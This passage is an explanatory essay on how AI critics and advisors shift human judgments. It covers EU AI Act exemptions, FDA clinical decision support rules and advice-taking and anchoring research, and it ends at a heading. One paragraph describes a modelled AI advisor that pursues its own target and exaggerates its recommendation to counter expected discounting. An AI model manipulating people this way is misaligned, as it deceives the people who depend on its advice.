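# How much AI critics and advisors change human judgments

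## Rules that exempt AI feedback on human work

Many people now show their work to an AI system before they sign it, and many organisations run software that automatically checks finished work. Lawmakers, regulators and publishers mostly treat this kind of AI as less risky than AI that does the work or makes the decision itself, because a person remains the author and has the final say. An *exemption rule* places lighter duties on AI that supports or improves human work than on AI that produces the work or makes the decision. Such a rule is reasonable if AI feedback changes people's conclusions little or mostly improves them. Experiments can test whether either condition holds.

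An official at a benefits office might finish an assessment and refuse a claim because she puts the household's income at 1,450 euros a month, above the limit of 1,300. An AI system then compares the finished assessment with the documents in the file and flags that her figure contradicts the payslips, which add up to 1,150. The system recommends nothing. The official goes back to the payslips, sees that she counted one of them twice, and grants the claim.

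The official can be fully responsible for the decision even though the software was a large part of its cause. On the usual view, she made the judgment, because she weighed the flag against the evidence, could have dismissed it, and put her name on the decision. But without the flag, the refusal would have stood, and the software selected the one detail in a long file that she looked at again. If it had flagged a different detail, such as an unexplained bank transfer, she might have become surer of the refusal.

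The *author* is the person who produces the work or reaches the judgment and is responsible for it. An *advisor* is a person or AI that gives its own answer or recommendation to someone who makes the final judgment. A *critic* is a person or AI that points out faults in someone else's work without producing any of it. The benefits software is a critic, but it would have been an advisor if it had displayed the word "eligible". The difference is small when only two outcomes are possible, because a critic that finds the decisive fault in a refusal has nearly recommended granting the benefit.

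What the person concludes before seeing any AI output on the case is the *initial judgment*. The *shift* is the difference between the initial and the final judgment, whether or not it is an improvement. The *accuracy gain* is how much closer to the truth the final judgment is than the initial one. For a numerical judgment, with J₀ for the initial value, J₁ for the final value and T for the truth:

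- shift = |J₁ − J₀|
- accuracy gain = |J₀ − T| − |J₁ − T|

The official moved from 1,450 to 1,150, a shift of 300. If the true income was 1,150, her accuracy gain was also 300. If the household had a second, undeclared job that brought the true figure to 1,450, the same shift of 300 produced an accuracy gain of minus 300. A large shift can therefore be a large improvement, and its size alone does not tell anyone which of the two has happened. The two quantities do constrain each other: the accuracy gain, positive or negative, can never be bigger than the shift. A critic that hardly moves anyone can do little harm and little good. (Studies of advice usually report the shift as a *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the initial judgment to the advice that a person travels.)

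### The European exemption for work that a person has finished

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its main duties to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, in eight areas ranging from biometrics to the administration of justice. Judging who is eligible for essential public benefits is one of these uses, so software that a benefits office uses for this is high-risk by default.

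Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. In the official wording, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, a system escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Any one of four conditions is enough. Conditions (a) and (d) are about routine work around a decision, such as sorting documents or indexing a file. Conditions (b) and (c) are about feedback on work that a person has already done:

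- Condition (b) applies to a system "intended to improve the result of a previously completed human activity".
- Condition (c) applies to a system that detects decision-making patterns, or deviations from earlier patterns, and whose purpose is not to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review".

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation. A tool that scored how plausible a claimant's finances look would therefore presumably lose the exemption, while a tool that only matches two figures has a fair chance of keeping it.

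The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides whether the system is exempt. It must document its assessment beforehand, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 6(3) unchanged but shortened the register entry, so providers no longer have to file a summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption. An exempt system also falls outside Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, which requires providers of high-risk systems to help users stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine.

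The EU legislature gave its reasons in recital 53 of the Act's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Recital 53* page. A system that improves completed work "provides only an additional layer to a human activity with consequently lowered risk". The legislature's example is software that polishes the language of an already drafted document, for instance its professional tone or academic style. For condition (c), the example is software that learns a teacher's grading pattern and then flags marks that depart from it. Because this software compares the teacher's marks with her own past marks, following it makes her more consistent, but it makes her more accurate only if those past marks were right.

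Recital 53 also defines "material influence". A system has no material influence on a decision if it does not change the substance of the decision, "and thereby the outcome", whether a person or a machine makes it.

### How the Commission reads conditions (b) and (c)

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published a detailed interpretation for consultation, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Paragraphs 84 to 102 cover the exemption in general and then conditions (a) to (c).

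Under the general part, the four conditions are alternatives. A system that meets one of them may count as posing no significant risk "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and nobody assesses the risk separately. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the decision. Providers cannot avoid this requirement by splitting up a product, because a module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose joint output materially influences an individual decision.

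The Commission's distinction under condition (a), the narrow procedural task, is also useful for assessing feedback. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders or marks exact duplicates can qualify. Software that labels a document "useful" or "less useful", or attaches a score or rank, probably cannot, because it judges the value of material that bears on the decision.

Condition (b) has three requirements: a person has completed an activity, the activity led to a result, and the AI improves that result, for example by making it clearer "without changing the outcome or conclusion". The Commission argues that the legislature deliberately chose "improve" over "review", so the provider must not intend the system to give a "materially different result". The system may "verify or refine" what the person did, but an AI that checks a decision or a building plan and produces a substantially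 different solution does not meet the condition.

The examples of systems that qualify include "systems that flag errors or contradictions in finalized human work" as quality assurance. The software in the benefits office fits this description almost exactly. Other qualifying systems link each conclusion in a decision to the evidence for it, or convert content that a person has validated into an accessible format.

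Condition (c) gives the software a larger role, as the Commission acknowledges. Here the comparison with past decisions may inform a human review that ends up changing or replacing the original assessment. In exchange the Commission sets three limits:

- The person must have taken every necessary step of the assessment before the system runs.
- The system may only compare, after the event, whether a decision fits earlier ones. It may not work out criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment with them.
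- A person must carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review, which takes in the system's output together with the elements of the original assessment.

To make that review possible, the Commission wants such a system to flag the discrepancy and give information about it. That seems sensible, but it is a guess about how reviewers will respond. The extra information may help them catch a mistaken flag, or it may just make the flag more convincing.

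Whether a system is exempt depends largely on when it is used. Condition (d) covers preparation before an assessment, and under it a system that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role and gets no exemption. Once the official has finished, software that evaluates her work on the same case and finds a contradiction in it can count as quality assurance. The Commission thus treats a finished judgment as less easily swayed than one still being made.

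### Intended output and actual change of mind

In the benefits office, the official produced every result, including the materially different one. Condition (b) depends on what the provider intends the system to do, which the provider decides before the system reaches the market. Its wording does not account for how often officials later reverse their decisions after a flag, even if they reverse one in five. Neither Article 6(3) nor paragraphs 84 to 102 of the draft require anyone to record initial judgments, count reversals, or find out whether the reversals were correct.

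Condition (c) comes closer to addressing the problem, since it recognizes that the person may change her mind and requires a proper review when she does. But a provider needs to meet only one of the conditions, so if its error-flagging tool fits condition (b), it does not have to arrange that review.

On one defensible reading, this gap does not exist. Recital 53 refers to decision-making "whether human or automated", so influence on a human's decision counts. The European Commission adds that an improvement under condition (b) should not change the "rights, protection, legal or economic position" of the people affected. A monthly payment changes the economic position of a family that would otherwise have received nothing. On this reading, a tool whose flags regularly reverse decisions has a material influence, the narrow interpretation applies, and the tool is high-risk whatever its provider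 intended. The Commission also says that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The narrow reading probably captures the purpose of Article 6(3) better, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's example, because a tool that flags errors in finalised decisions is of little use unless people sometimes change a decision in response. The two would be compatible if only the system's own edits counted as a change of position, and not changes a person makes after a flag, but then a critic could change decisions through its flags and still be exempt. If the narrow reading is right, a provider cannot know whether its critic is exempt without knowing how people react to it, an empirical question that the draft leaves to the provider's judgment.

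Evidence on this point could change which systems are exempt. Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete a condition from the list if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Article 6(6) allows it to add conditions if there is evidence that other kinds of system are harmless.

### Where the European rules stand

The guidelines do not appear to be final yet. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026, and the delay played a key role in speeding the Digital Omnibus through, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The consultation on the draft was extended to 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). In September, the Commission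 still referred to the guidelines as a draft on its help site, in *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Uuk (2026) listed the main developments up to 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and adoption was not among them. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

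The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only once its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its checking software in 2027 may therefore have until 2030 to comply, even if the software turns out to be high-risk.

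### American software that advises clinicians

The United States has an older exemption for medicine. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, provides a transcript of the guidance in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

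Software has to meet four criteria, and here it needs all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
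4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The American exclusion can cover both critics and advisors. If they meet all the criteria, it covers alerts that a new prescription interacts badly with another drug, notices that a doctor has ordered a redundant test and should cancel it, and software that ranks the treatment options for a patient's arthritis. In this respect it is wider than the European exemption, under which an AI that recommends an outcome in the individual case before the human assessment can hardly qualify.

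Under the fourth criterion, Congress requires that clinicians be able to check the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers support this by stating whom the software is for and which inputs it needs, describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and showing the clinician any missing or unusual data for the patient. The agency defines automation bias as the human propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. *Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong and the person would have been right. The FDA's discussion of automation bias does not cover *under-reliance*, which means rejecting the AI when it is right and the person is wrong.

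The fourth criterion requires that clinicians have the opportunity to examine the basis of a recommendation, so software can still qualify for the exclusion if they don't examine it. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets this criterion, which is more than the European provisions on feedback require. Such a test can show that clinicians understand the explanation on the screen, but not necessarily how often they would have decided differently without it.

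The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with another on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. This software still fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards a specific output or directive as going beyond support. But the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may name one antibiotic for the doctor to consider, or turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a comparison with the 2022 version by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes this as a relaxation.

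The FDA's relaxation of the rule for single recommendations is awkward because a ranked list at least shows the doctor that alternatives exist. When software gives only one recommendation, someone has already judged that the alternatives are not worth showing. The National Law Review noted that the FDA does not explain how it will decide that only one option is appropriate.

The other notable revision is about urgent decisions. The earlier guidance counted time pressure against software under the third criterion. The FDA has moved it to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. So a tool that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours remains a device, while one that estimates longer-term cardiovascular risk from the patient's weight, smoking and blood pressure may escape enforcement. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways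 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged and pointed out that the FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

### Copy-editing that authors need not disclose

Scientific publishers also exempt some uses of AI from their disclosure rules. After ChatGPT appeared, Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, required authors to document their use of a large language model in the paper, but they did not have to declare "AI assisted copy editing". The publisher defined this as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The AI could change wording and formatting, but it could not do generative editorial work or create content on its own. Authors also had to agree that the edited text still reflected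 their original work.

This exemption is close to the example of language polishing in recital 53 and has the same weakness. An edit accepted for style can change what a paper claims, as when a writer accepts a suggestion to replace "may" with "does". The publisher relied on authors to notice such changes.

### What the rules take for granted

These exemption rules rest on claims about how people behave. None of them needs every claim on this list, and experiments could show any of the claims to be false:

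- **A finished judgment holds.** Someone who has reached a conclusion before the AI comments will mostly keep it, or will change it only for good reason. Conditions (b) and (c) of Article 6(3) depend on this.
- **Finding fault moves people less than giving an answer.** The Commission's treatment of error-flagging as an auxiliary function depends on this.
- **People who can check do check.** Given the basis for a recommendation and enough time, they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The American exclusion depends on this, and so does "proper human review" in condition (c).
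- **Wording is separable from substance.** An AI can improve how a text reads while its author's claims and opinions stay the same. Recital 53 and the publisher's policy both depend on this.
- **Influence is a matter of single decisions.** If the effect on each decision is small, the effect of one system on thousands of people who use it is small too.

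## How far people move toward advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how much people change a judgment after getting a second opinion. They mostly use numerical estimates, so that they can measure exactly how far someone has moved. The second opinion is nearly always another answer rather than a critique of the first, so the results apply more directly to advisors than to critics.

The standard design is the *judge-advisor system*, in which the judge is whoever has to give the answer. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, ran a typical version with 189 students, who estimated airline distances between European capitals. A student gave an initial estimate and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 7. She then saw an earlier participant's estimate for the same two cities and gave a second estimate, changed or unchanged, with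 a new confidence rating. One group saw no advice between estimates, which shows the effect of practice and reconsideration alone.

Researchers usually express the revision as the weight of advice. With J₀ for the initial estimate, J₁ for the final one and A for the advice:

weight of advice = (J₁ − J₀) / (A − J₀)

If a student guesses 1,000 kilometres, sees advice of 1,400 and settles on 1,100, she has moved 100 of the 400 kilometres toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The shift is the weight multiplied by the difference between the first guess and the advice.

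### When the formula misleads

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the advisor had said 1,010 and the student had rounded her answer to 1,020, her weight would be 2, even though the change was trivial. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the weight is undefined.

Close advice can also make people more confident in their estimates, which the formula does not measure. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) generated advice that differed from each participant's own estimate by between 5% and 75%. In the first of their six experiments, people who received the closest advice kept their estimate in about 80% of cases, which counts as a weight of zero, but they became more confident because they used the advice as confirmation. An AI system that agrees with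 an official's finished assessment could likewise make her surer of it without changing any figures.

In the same experiments, the weight people gave the advice rose steeply as the advice moved away from their initial estimate, then slowly declined. Their shift toward the advice kept growing with distance, so advice that seems far-fetched can get modest weight and still move people a long way.

Researchers usually set the ratio to 0 when a participant moves away from the advice and to 1 when a participant overshoots it. Together, these make up fewer than 5% of cases, according to Schultze and colleagues. The first adjustment raises the average slightly because it treats people who reacted against the advice as if they had ignored it.

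The choice of average can matter far more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played city managers and made forecasts, such as the number of applicants for a municipal grant. When the advice came from what the game called an enterprise AI, the average of the individual ratios was 0.38, but a single weight fitted to all the same forecasts at once was 0.65. The fitted weight depends mostly on rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast, and participants apparently moved proportionally further in those rounds. The same behaviour can therefore look like stubbornness or deference, depending on which number is reported.

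### Averages, and the people behind them

The broadest summary comes from Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, who pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. How far they went depended on how the experimenters had described the advisor:

- 32% for descriptions that suggested low quality
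- 37% for neutral descriptions
- 48% for descriptions that suggested high quality

The difference between low and neutral quality was too small to be reliable. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture did not predict how far people moved toward advice. These averages may be slightly too high, since a test for publication bias suggested that some studies that found low weights were never published.

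People moved almost a third of the way toward an advisor's answer even when the experimenters had presented the advisor as poor. Some of this movement may be sensible, because a weak advisor still knows something, and some may occur because any number pulls people's judgments toward it, whether or not it is informative. The advisor's reputation also had a large effect on how far people moved. Bailey and colleagues point out that when people are wrong about the quality of advice, they give accurate advice too little weight or inaccurate advice too much.

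The average of 0.37 includes people who ignore the advice and people who adopt it fully, so a typical person does not necessarily move 37% of the way. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, reanalyzed more than 100,000 individual revisions from 49 studies. Its dual-hurdle model first estimates whether a judge declines the advice, adopts it outright or compromises, and then estimates how far she moves if she compromises. Compromise was the most common choice overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But people and studies differed a great deal, and in some studies more judges declined the advice than compromised.

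Suppose that four out of ten people ignore a piece of advice, one adopts it fully, and five move 54% of the way toward it. The average weight on the advice is 0.37, but no one's own weight is close to that. The share of people who move at all is at least as useful as the average for understanding how an AI advisor affects decisions.

### Why people favour their own estimate

In most of these experiments, the judge and advisor are about equally good at the task, so a judge who treated both opinions alike would give the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it much less, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

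One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know their own reasons but see only the advisor's conclusion. An assessor remembers why she gave an essay 74 points, but sees only the advisor's score of 60. Another explanation is that people think they are better judges than the advisor. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared the two accounts and found that neither adequately explains the discounting. Their participants tended to average when they combined other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when they revised their own, although they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. The fact that an estimate is their own seems to affect how much weight people give it.

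Some discounting of advice is reasonable. *Receiving other people's advice* found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, as they should if they know more than the advisor. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias also defends discounting, arguing that people may need detailed reasons to make detailed choices, and that they have such reasons only for their own view. An official who must justify a refusal in writing is in that position. This is a good argument for being able to explain a decision, but it does not make her original estimate more accurate.

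### Why moving halfway is often the accurate response

Two people who make independent mistakes will sometimes err in opposite directions, and then their errors partly cancel when someone averages their estimates. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out how much weight the advice deserves. They assumed that neither person is biased, that their errors are independent, and that each has a known error variance, which here is the average squared error. Writing V for the error variance:

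best weight of advice = V(judge) / (V(judge) + V(advisor))

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75. As long as both variances are finite and above zero, the best weight is never 0 or 1, so the judge can always gain from an unbiased second opinion.

The same assumptions show how much accuracy a judge loses by discounting advice. If she gives the advice weight w, the error variance of her final estimate is (1 − w)² V(judge) + w² V(advisor). When she and the advisor are equally accurate, moving halfway toward the advice cuts her error variance to 50% of its original value, and moving only 37% of the way cuts it to about 53%, so she loses almost nothing by discounting. She loses more when the advisor is much better. If the advisor's error variance is a third of hers,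 the best weight cuts her error variance to 25% of its original value, while a weight of 0.37 cuts it only to 44%.

A weight of 0.37 is harmful on average only if the advisor is very poor. By the formula, the advisor's error variance would have to be more than 4.4 times the judge's.

Moving toward advice can make people more accurate, which is the main reason not to treat a shift as harm in itself. If an AI advisor is about as good as the person it advises and makes different mistakes, someone who never moves ignores useful information. According to Schultze and colleagues, one of the most robust findings of this research is that people become more accurate when they take advice from an independent and well-meaning source. In the first part of the city manager game, the forecasters' average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6, although the game had no comparison group without advice.

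But the reply depends on its assumptions, and independence is the one most likely to fail in an office. If a model has learned from the assessor's own past decisions, it will share some of her mistakes, and averaging won't remove those. An advisor may also not be trying to help. Liu and Sinchaisri model an advisor that has its own target, knows how much weight the judge will give its recommendation, and exaggerates to compensate. In their formula, an advisor that wants to bring an estimate down from 74 to 68 and expects a weight of 0.37 recommends 57.8, so discounting the advice gives the judge little protection.

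### An applicant near the pass mark

An assessor gives an applicant 74 points, and the pass mark is 70. An AI advisor then recommends 60. If the assessor moves 37% of the way toward the advice, which is the average for an advisor with a neutral description, the final score is 74 − 0.37 × 14 = 68.8, and the applicant fails.

| Description of the advisor | Weight of advice | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
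| Low quality | 0.32 | 69.5 | Fail |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 68.8 | Fail |
| High quality | 0.48 | 67.3 | Fail |

The decision reverses in every row. Any weight on the advice above 4/14, or about 0.29, is enough to reverse it, so even an assessor who considers the advisor mediocre and mostly trusts herself will probably change her decision. Her final score will still be much closer to her original score than to the advisor's, so a rule based on whether she "mostly" decided for herself would miss the reversal.

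The 68.8 is an average, and individual assessors would end up at different scores. In the group of ten described earlier, four would stay at 74 and pass the applicant, one would adopt the 60, and five would move to 66.4. The applicant's result would depend on which assessor got the file.

The assessor is right to reverse the decision and fail the applicant if assessor and advisor are equally good, their scores typically miss by about 7 points (a standard deviation of 7), and nobody knows anything else about the applicant. Before the advice, the chance that the applicant's true score is at least 70 is about 72%. Given both scores, the best estimate is 67 and the chance falls to about 27%, so more than one in four such applicants deserved to pass. If this applicant's true score is 66, the 5.2-point shift makes the assessor's score 5.2 points more accurate. If it is 72, the same shift makes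 the score 1.2 points less accurate, and the applicant loses a deserved place.

The example also shows why advice changes decisions mostly in borderline cases. With the same advice, an applicant's initial score of 90 would have fallen to 78.9, still well above the cutoff.

### Whether AI advice gets more weight than human advice

An influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people estimating visual quantities, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less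 than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Later work explained much of the conflict. The MIT article describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, attributed part of the disagreement to method. Some researchers ask people which source they prefer, while others observe how people use the advice.

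People may prefer one source of advice without moving further toward it. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises forecasting studies in which people, when asked, preferred advice that combined human and algorithmic input. But when they were simply shown advice, they revised about half of their forecasts regardless of whether it came from an expert, an algorithm or both. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations, where participants rated AI advisors above human ones but the type of advisor made no difference to their donations.

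A recent comparison comes from the city manager game, which measured how much weight participants gave to advice from different sources. Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert, so participants seemed to favour the human slightly. The fitted weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, so by that measure they seemed to favour the enterprise AI. The ranking of humans and machines can thus depend on how the weights are calculated. None of the differences between the person-by-person averages was statistically reliable, and each source came with different tasks, so the game cannot settle which source people favour. When participants saw both AI recommendations at once, they gave their own forecast only about a third of the weight.

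On present evidence, people do not consistently give advice more or less weight because it comes from AI. How good they believe the advice is matters more, as it does with human advisors.

### How confident people respond when an AI contradicts them

Recent experiments have shifted from comparing sources of advice to testing which AI judgments people accept. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked them for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then judged the person either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of initial and final estimates.

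People whose estimates were near 0 or 100% hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, but moved more than anyone else when it disagreed. Those who had put the probability at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after hearing "Over 21". Those who started just under 50% moved only about 8 points after the same message.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would produce nearly the reverse of this from the same beliefs. The AI said "Over 21" for 83% of those who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. Someone who really believes the probability is 2.5% should therefore rise to about 7%, and someone at 45% to about 69%. In the participants' defence, their extreme answers may have been overconfident, and the contradiction may have reminded them of that. Their initial beliefs were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time.

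In this study, the firmest conclusions moved furthest when the AI disagreed. This is a problem for the exemption rules, which rely on people keeping to their finished judgments. Participants' accuracy rose to 66.2%, but the AI alone reached 76.3%, so they gained less than a third of the available improvement. Half of them had learned how accurate the AI was, and they changed their judgments in much the same way as the others.

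People resist an AI's judgment more when it accuses someone of lying. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector and the detector's confidence in it. In the group whose detector was 89% accurate, participants were 17 points more trusting than the detector on a 100-point scale when its verdict was "deceptive", but less than 3 points more suspicious when its verdict was "truthful". Participants' judgments differed more from the detector's when it was more confident that an account was deceptive.

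Part of that last result is mechanical, since anyone who avoids the ends of a scale will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But departures did not grow with the detector's confidence when its verdict was truthful, so the reluctance to accuse seems real. It also made the final scores less accurate. On a measure of how well scores separate lies from true accounts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. Nobody recorded an initial judgment, so the experiment cannot show how far the detector had moved people before they resisted it. Lay people usually do no better than chance at detecting lies, which suggests that the detector had moved them a good deal.

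A benefits official may react like these participants when a tool flags a claim she has granted, particularly if the flag implies that the claimant lied. She might accept a flag on a refusal more readily. This is a guess, but if it is right, a tool that is equally accurate on both kinds of decision could correct wrongful refusals more often than wrongful grants.

None of these experiments tested a current language model. The age estimates came from a model published in 2018, the lie detector was fictitious, and the city managers read numbers the researchers had chosen beforehand. The experiments are evidence of how people treat advice labeled "AI". Where today's systems are far better than the person they advise, the best weight to give their advice is higher than in most of these experiments, and habitually discounting it reduces accuracy more.

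### From estimates to reasoned conclusions

The 37% found by Bailey and colleagues is a poor prediction of how often a lawyer will change her reading of a contract. They included only numerical judgments, not choices between qualitatively different options, and most official decisions are not estimates of a quantity. In most of their samples, people also dealt with an anonymous advisor through a computer.

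A person answering a yes-or-no question can only keep their answer or switch to the one advised. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 such decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

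By these figures, advice corrected about 7 decisions in every 100 and made between 2 and 3 correct ones wrong. People gained overall, mainly because the AI was right more often than not. They were only moderately good at telling which advice to follow, and they more often erred by relying on the advice too little than too much. This weakens the assumption that a chance to check advice is enough.

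The 34% is close to the 37% from the numerical studies, but the first is the share of people who switch to a correct answer and the second is the average distance people move toward advice. In both choices and numerical judgments, people generally favour their own view but still change it often enough to alter many outcomes.

The case for moving halfway applies less well to judgments that aren't numbers. Halfway between scores of 74 and 60 is another reasonable score, but a compromise between two readings of a contract may be impossible to defend. The nearest equivalent is to become less certain and look again. Someone who was 90% sure of a conclusion can drop to 60% after a competent advisor disagrees, and investigate before she signs. An assessment form with only two options does not record this change in confidence.

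Participants in the numerical experiments usually see an estimate without an argument, while an AI system that comments on a legal opinion can explain its comments. If people discount advice partly because they cannot see the reasons behind it, an explanation should increase its weight. But an explanation also lets an expert check the reasoning, and she may give the advice less weight if she finds a flaw. The estimation experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. When people knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts or ratings of a service. This suggests that people are more open to influence on less clear-cut questions. However, these answers were still numbers, and people may be more reluctant to give up a conclusion they have argued for.

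Another difference from the laboratory is that people at work use the same advisor for months. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments on airline distances, advice on some pairs of cities improved people's initial estimates for other pairs, especially when the advice was good. An official who has worked with an AI system for a year has probably picked up some of its tendencies, good and bad. Her initial judgment on a new file then already partly reflects earlier advice, and comparing her views before and after the AI's latest output will miss that influence.

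## Anchoring, and whether judging first protects against it

An *anchor* is a value that someone sees before or during a judgment and that pulls the judgment toward itself, even when it carries no information. It can affect even people who know that the number means nothing. Advice deserves some weight because the advisor may know something. AI output can act as both advice and an anchor. A recommended score of 60 may contain information about the applicant and also pull the assessor's score closer to 60 than that information justifies.

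Exemption rules deal with anchoring mostly through timing. If the person finishes her judgment before the AI output appears, the output cannot shape her first reading of the file, though it might still change her mind afterwards.

### Random numbers in a quiz and in court

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The two meaningless numbers were 55 points apart, and the median estimates differed by 20 points, or 36% of that gap. That is close to the weight people give a neutral advisor, but the measures differ because participants in the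 wheel experiment made no estimate beforehand.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a similar experiment that Birte Englich and her colleagues ran on judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. Participants read the relevant law and the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said that the number was random. Participants judged whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

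In the original paper, *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), junior lawyers produced the number themselves by rolling dice, to leave no doubt about where it came from. The dice were loaded to give a three or a nine. Although 79% of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, their average sentence was about eight months after a nine and about five months after a three.

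The researchers also tried anchors more realistic than a sentencing demand set by dice. In one experiment, a journalist asked the judges a question that mentioned a sentence of either one or three years. In another, a spectator shouted "Set him free!" or demanded five years. Each time, the sentences moved toward the anchor. Experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers but felt more certain of their sentences.

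### Why a meaningless number moves people

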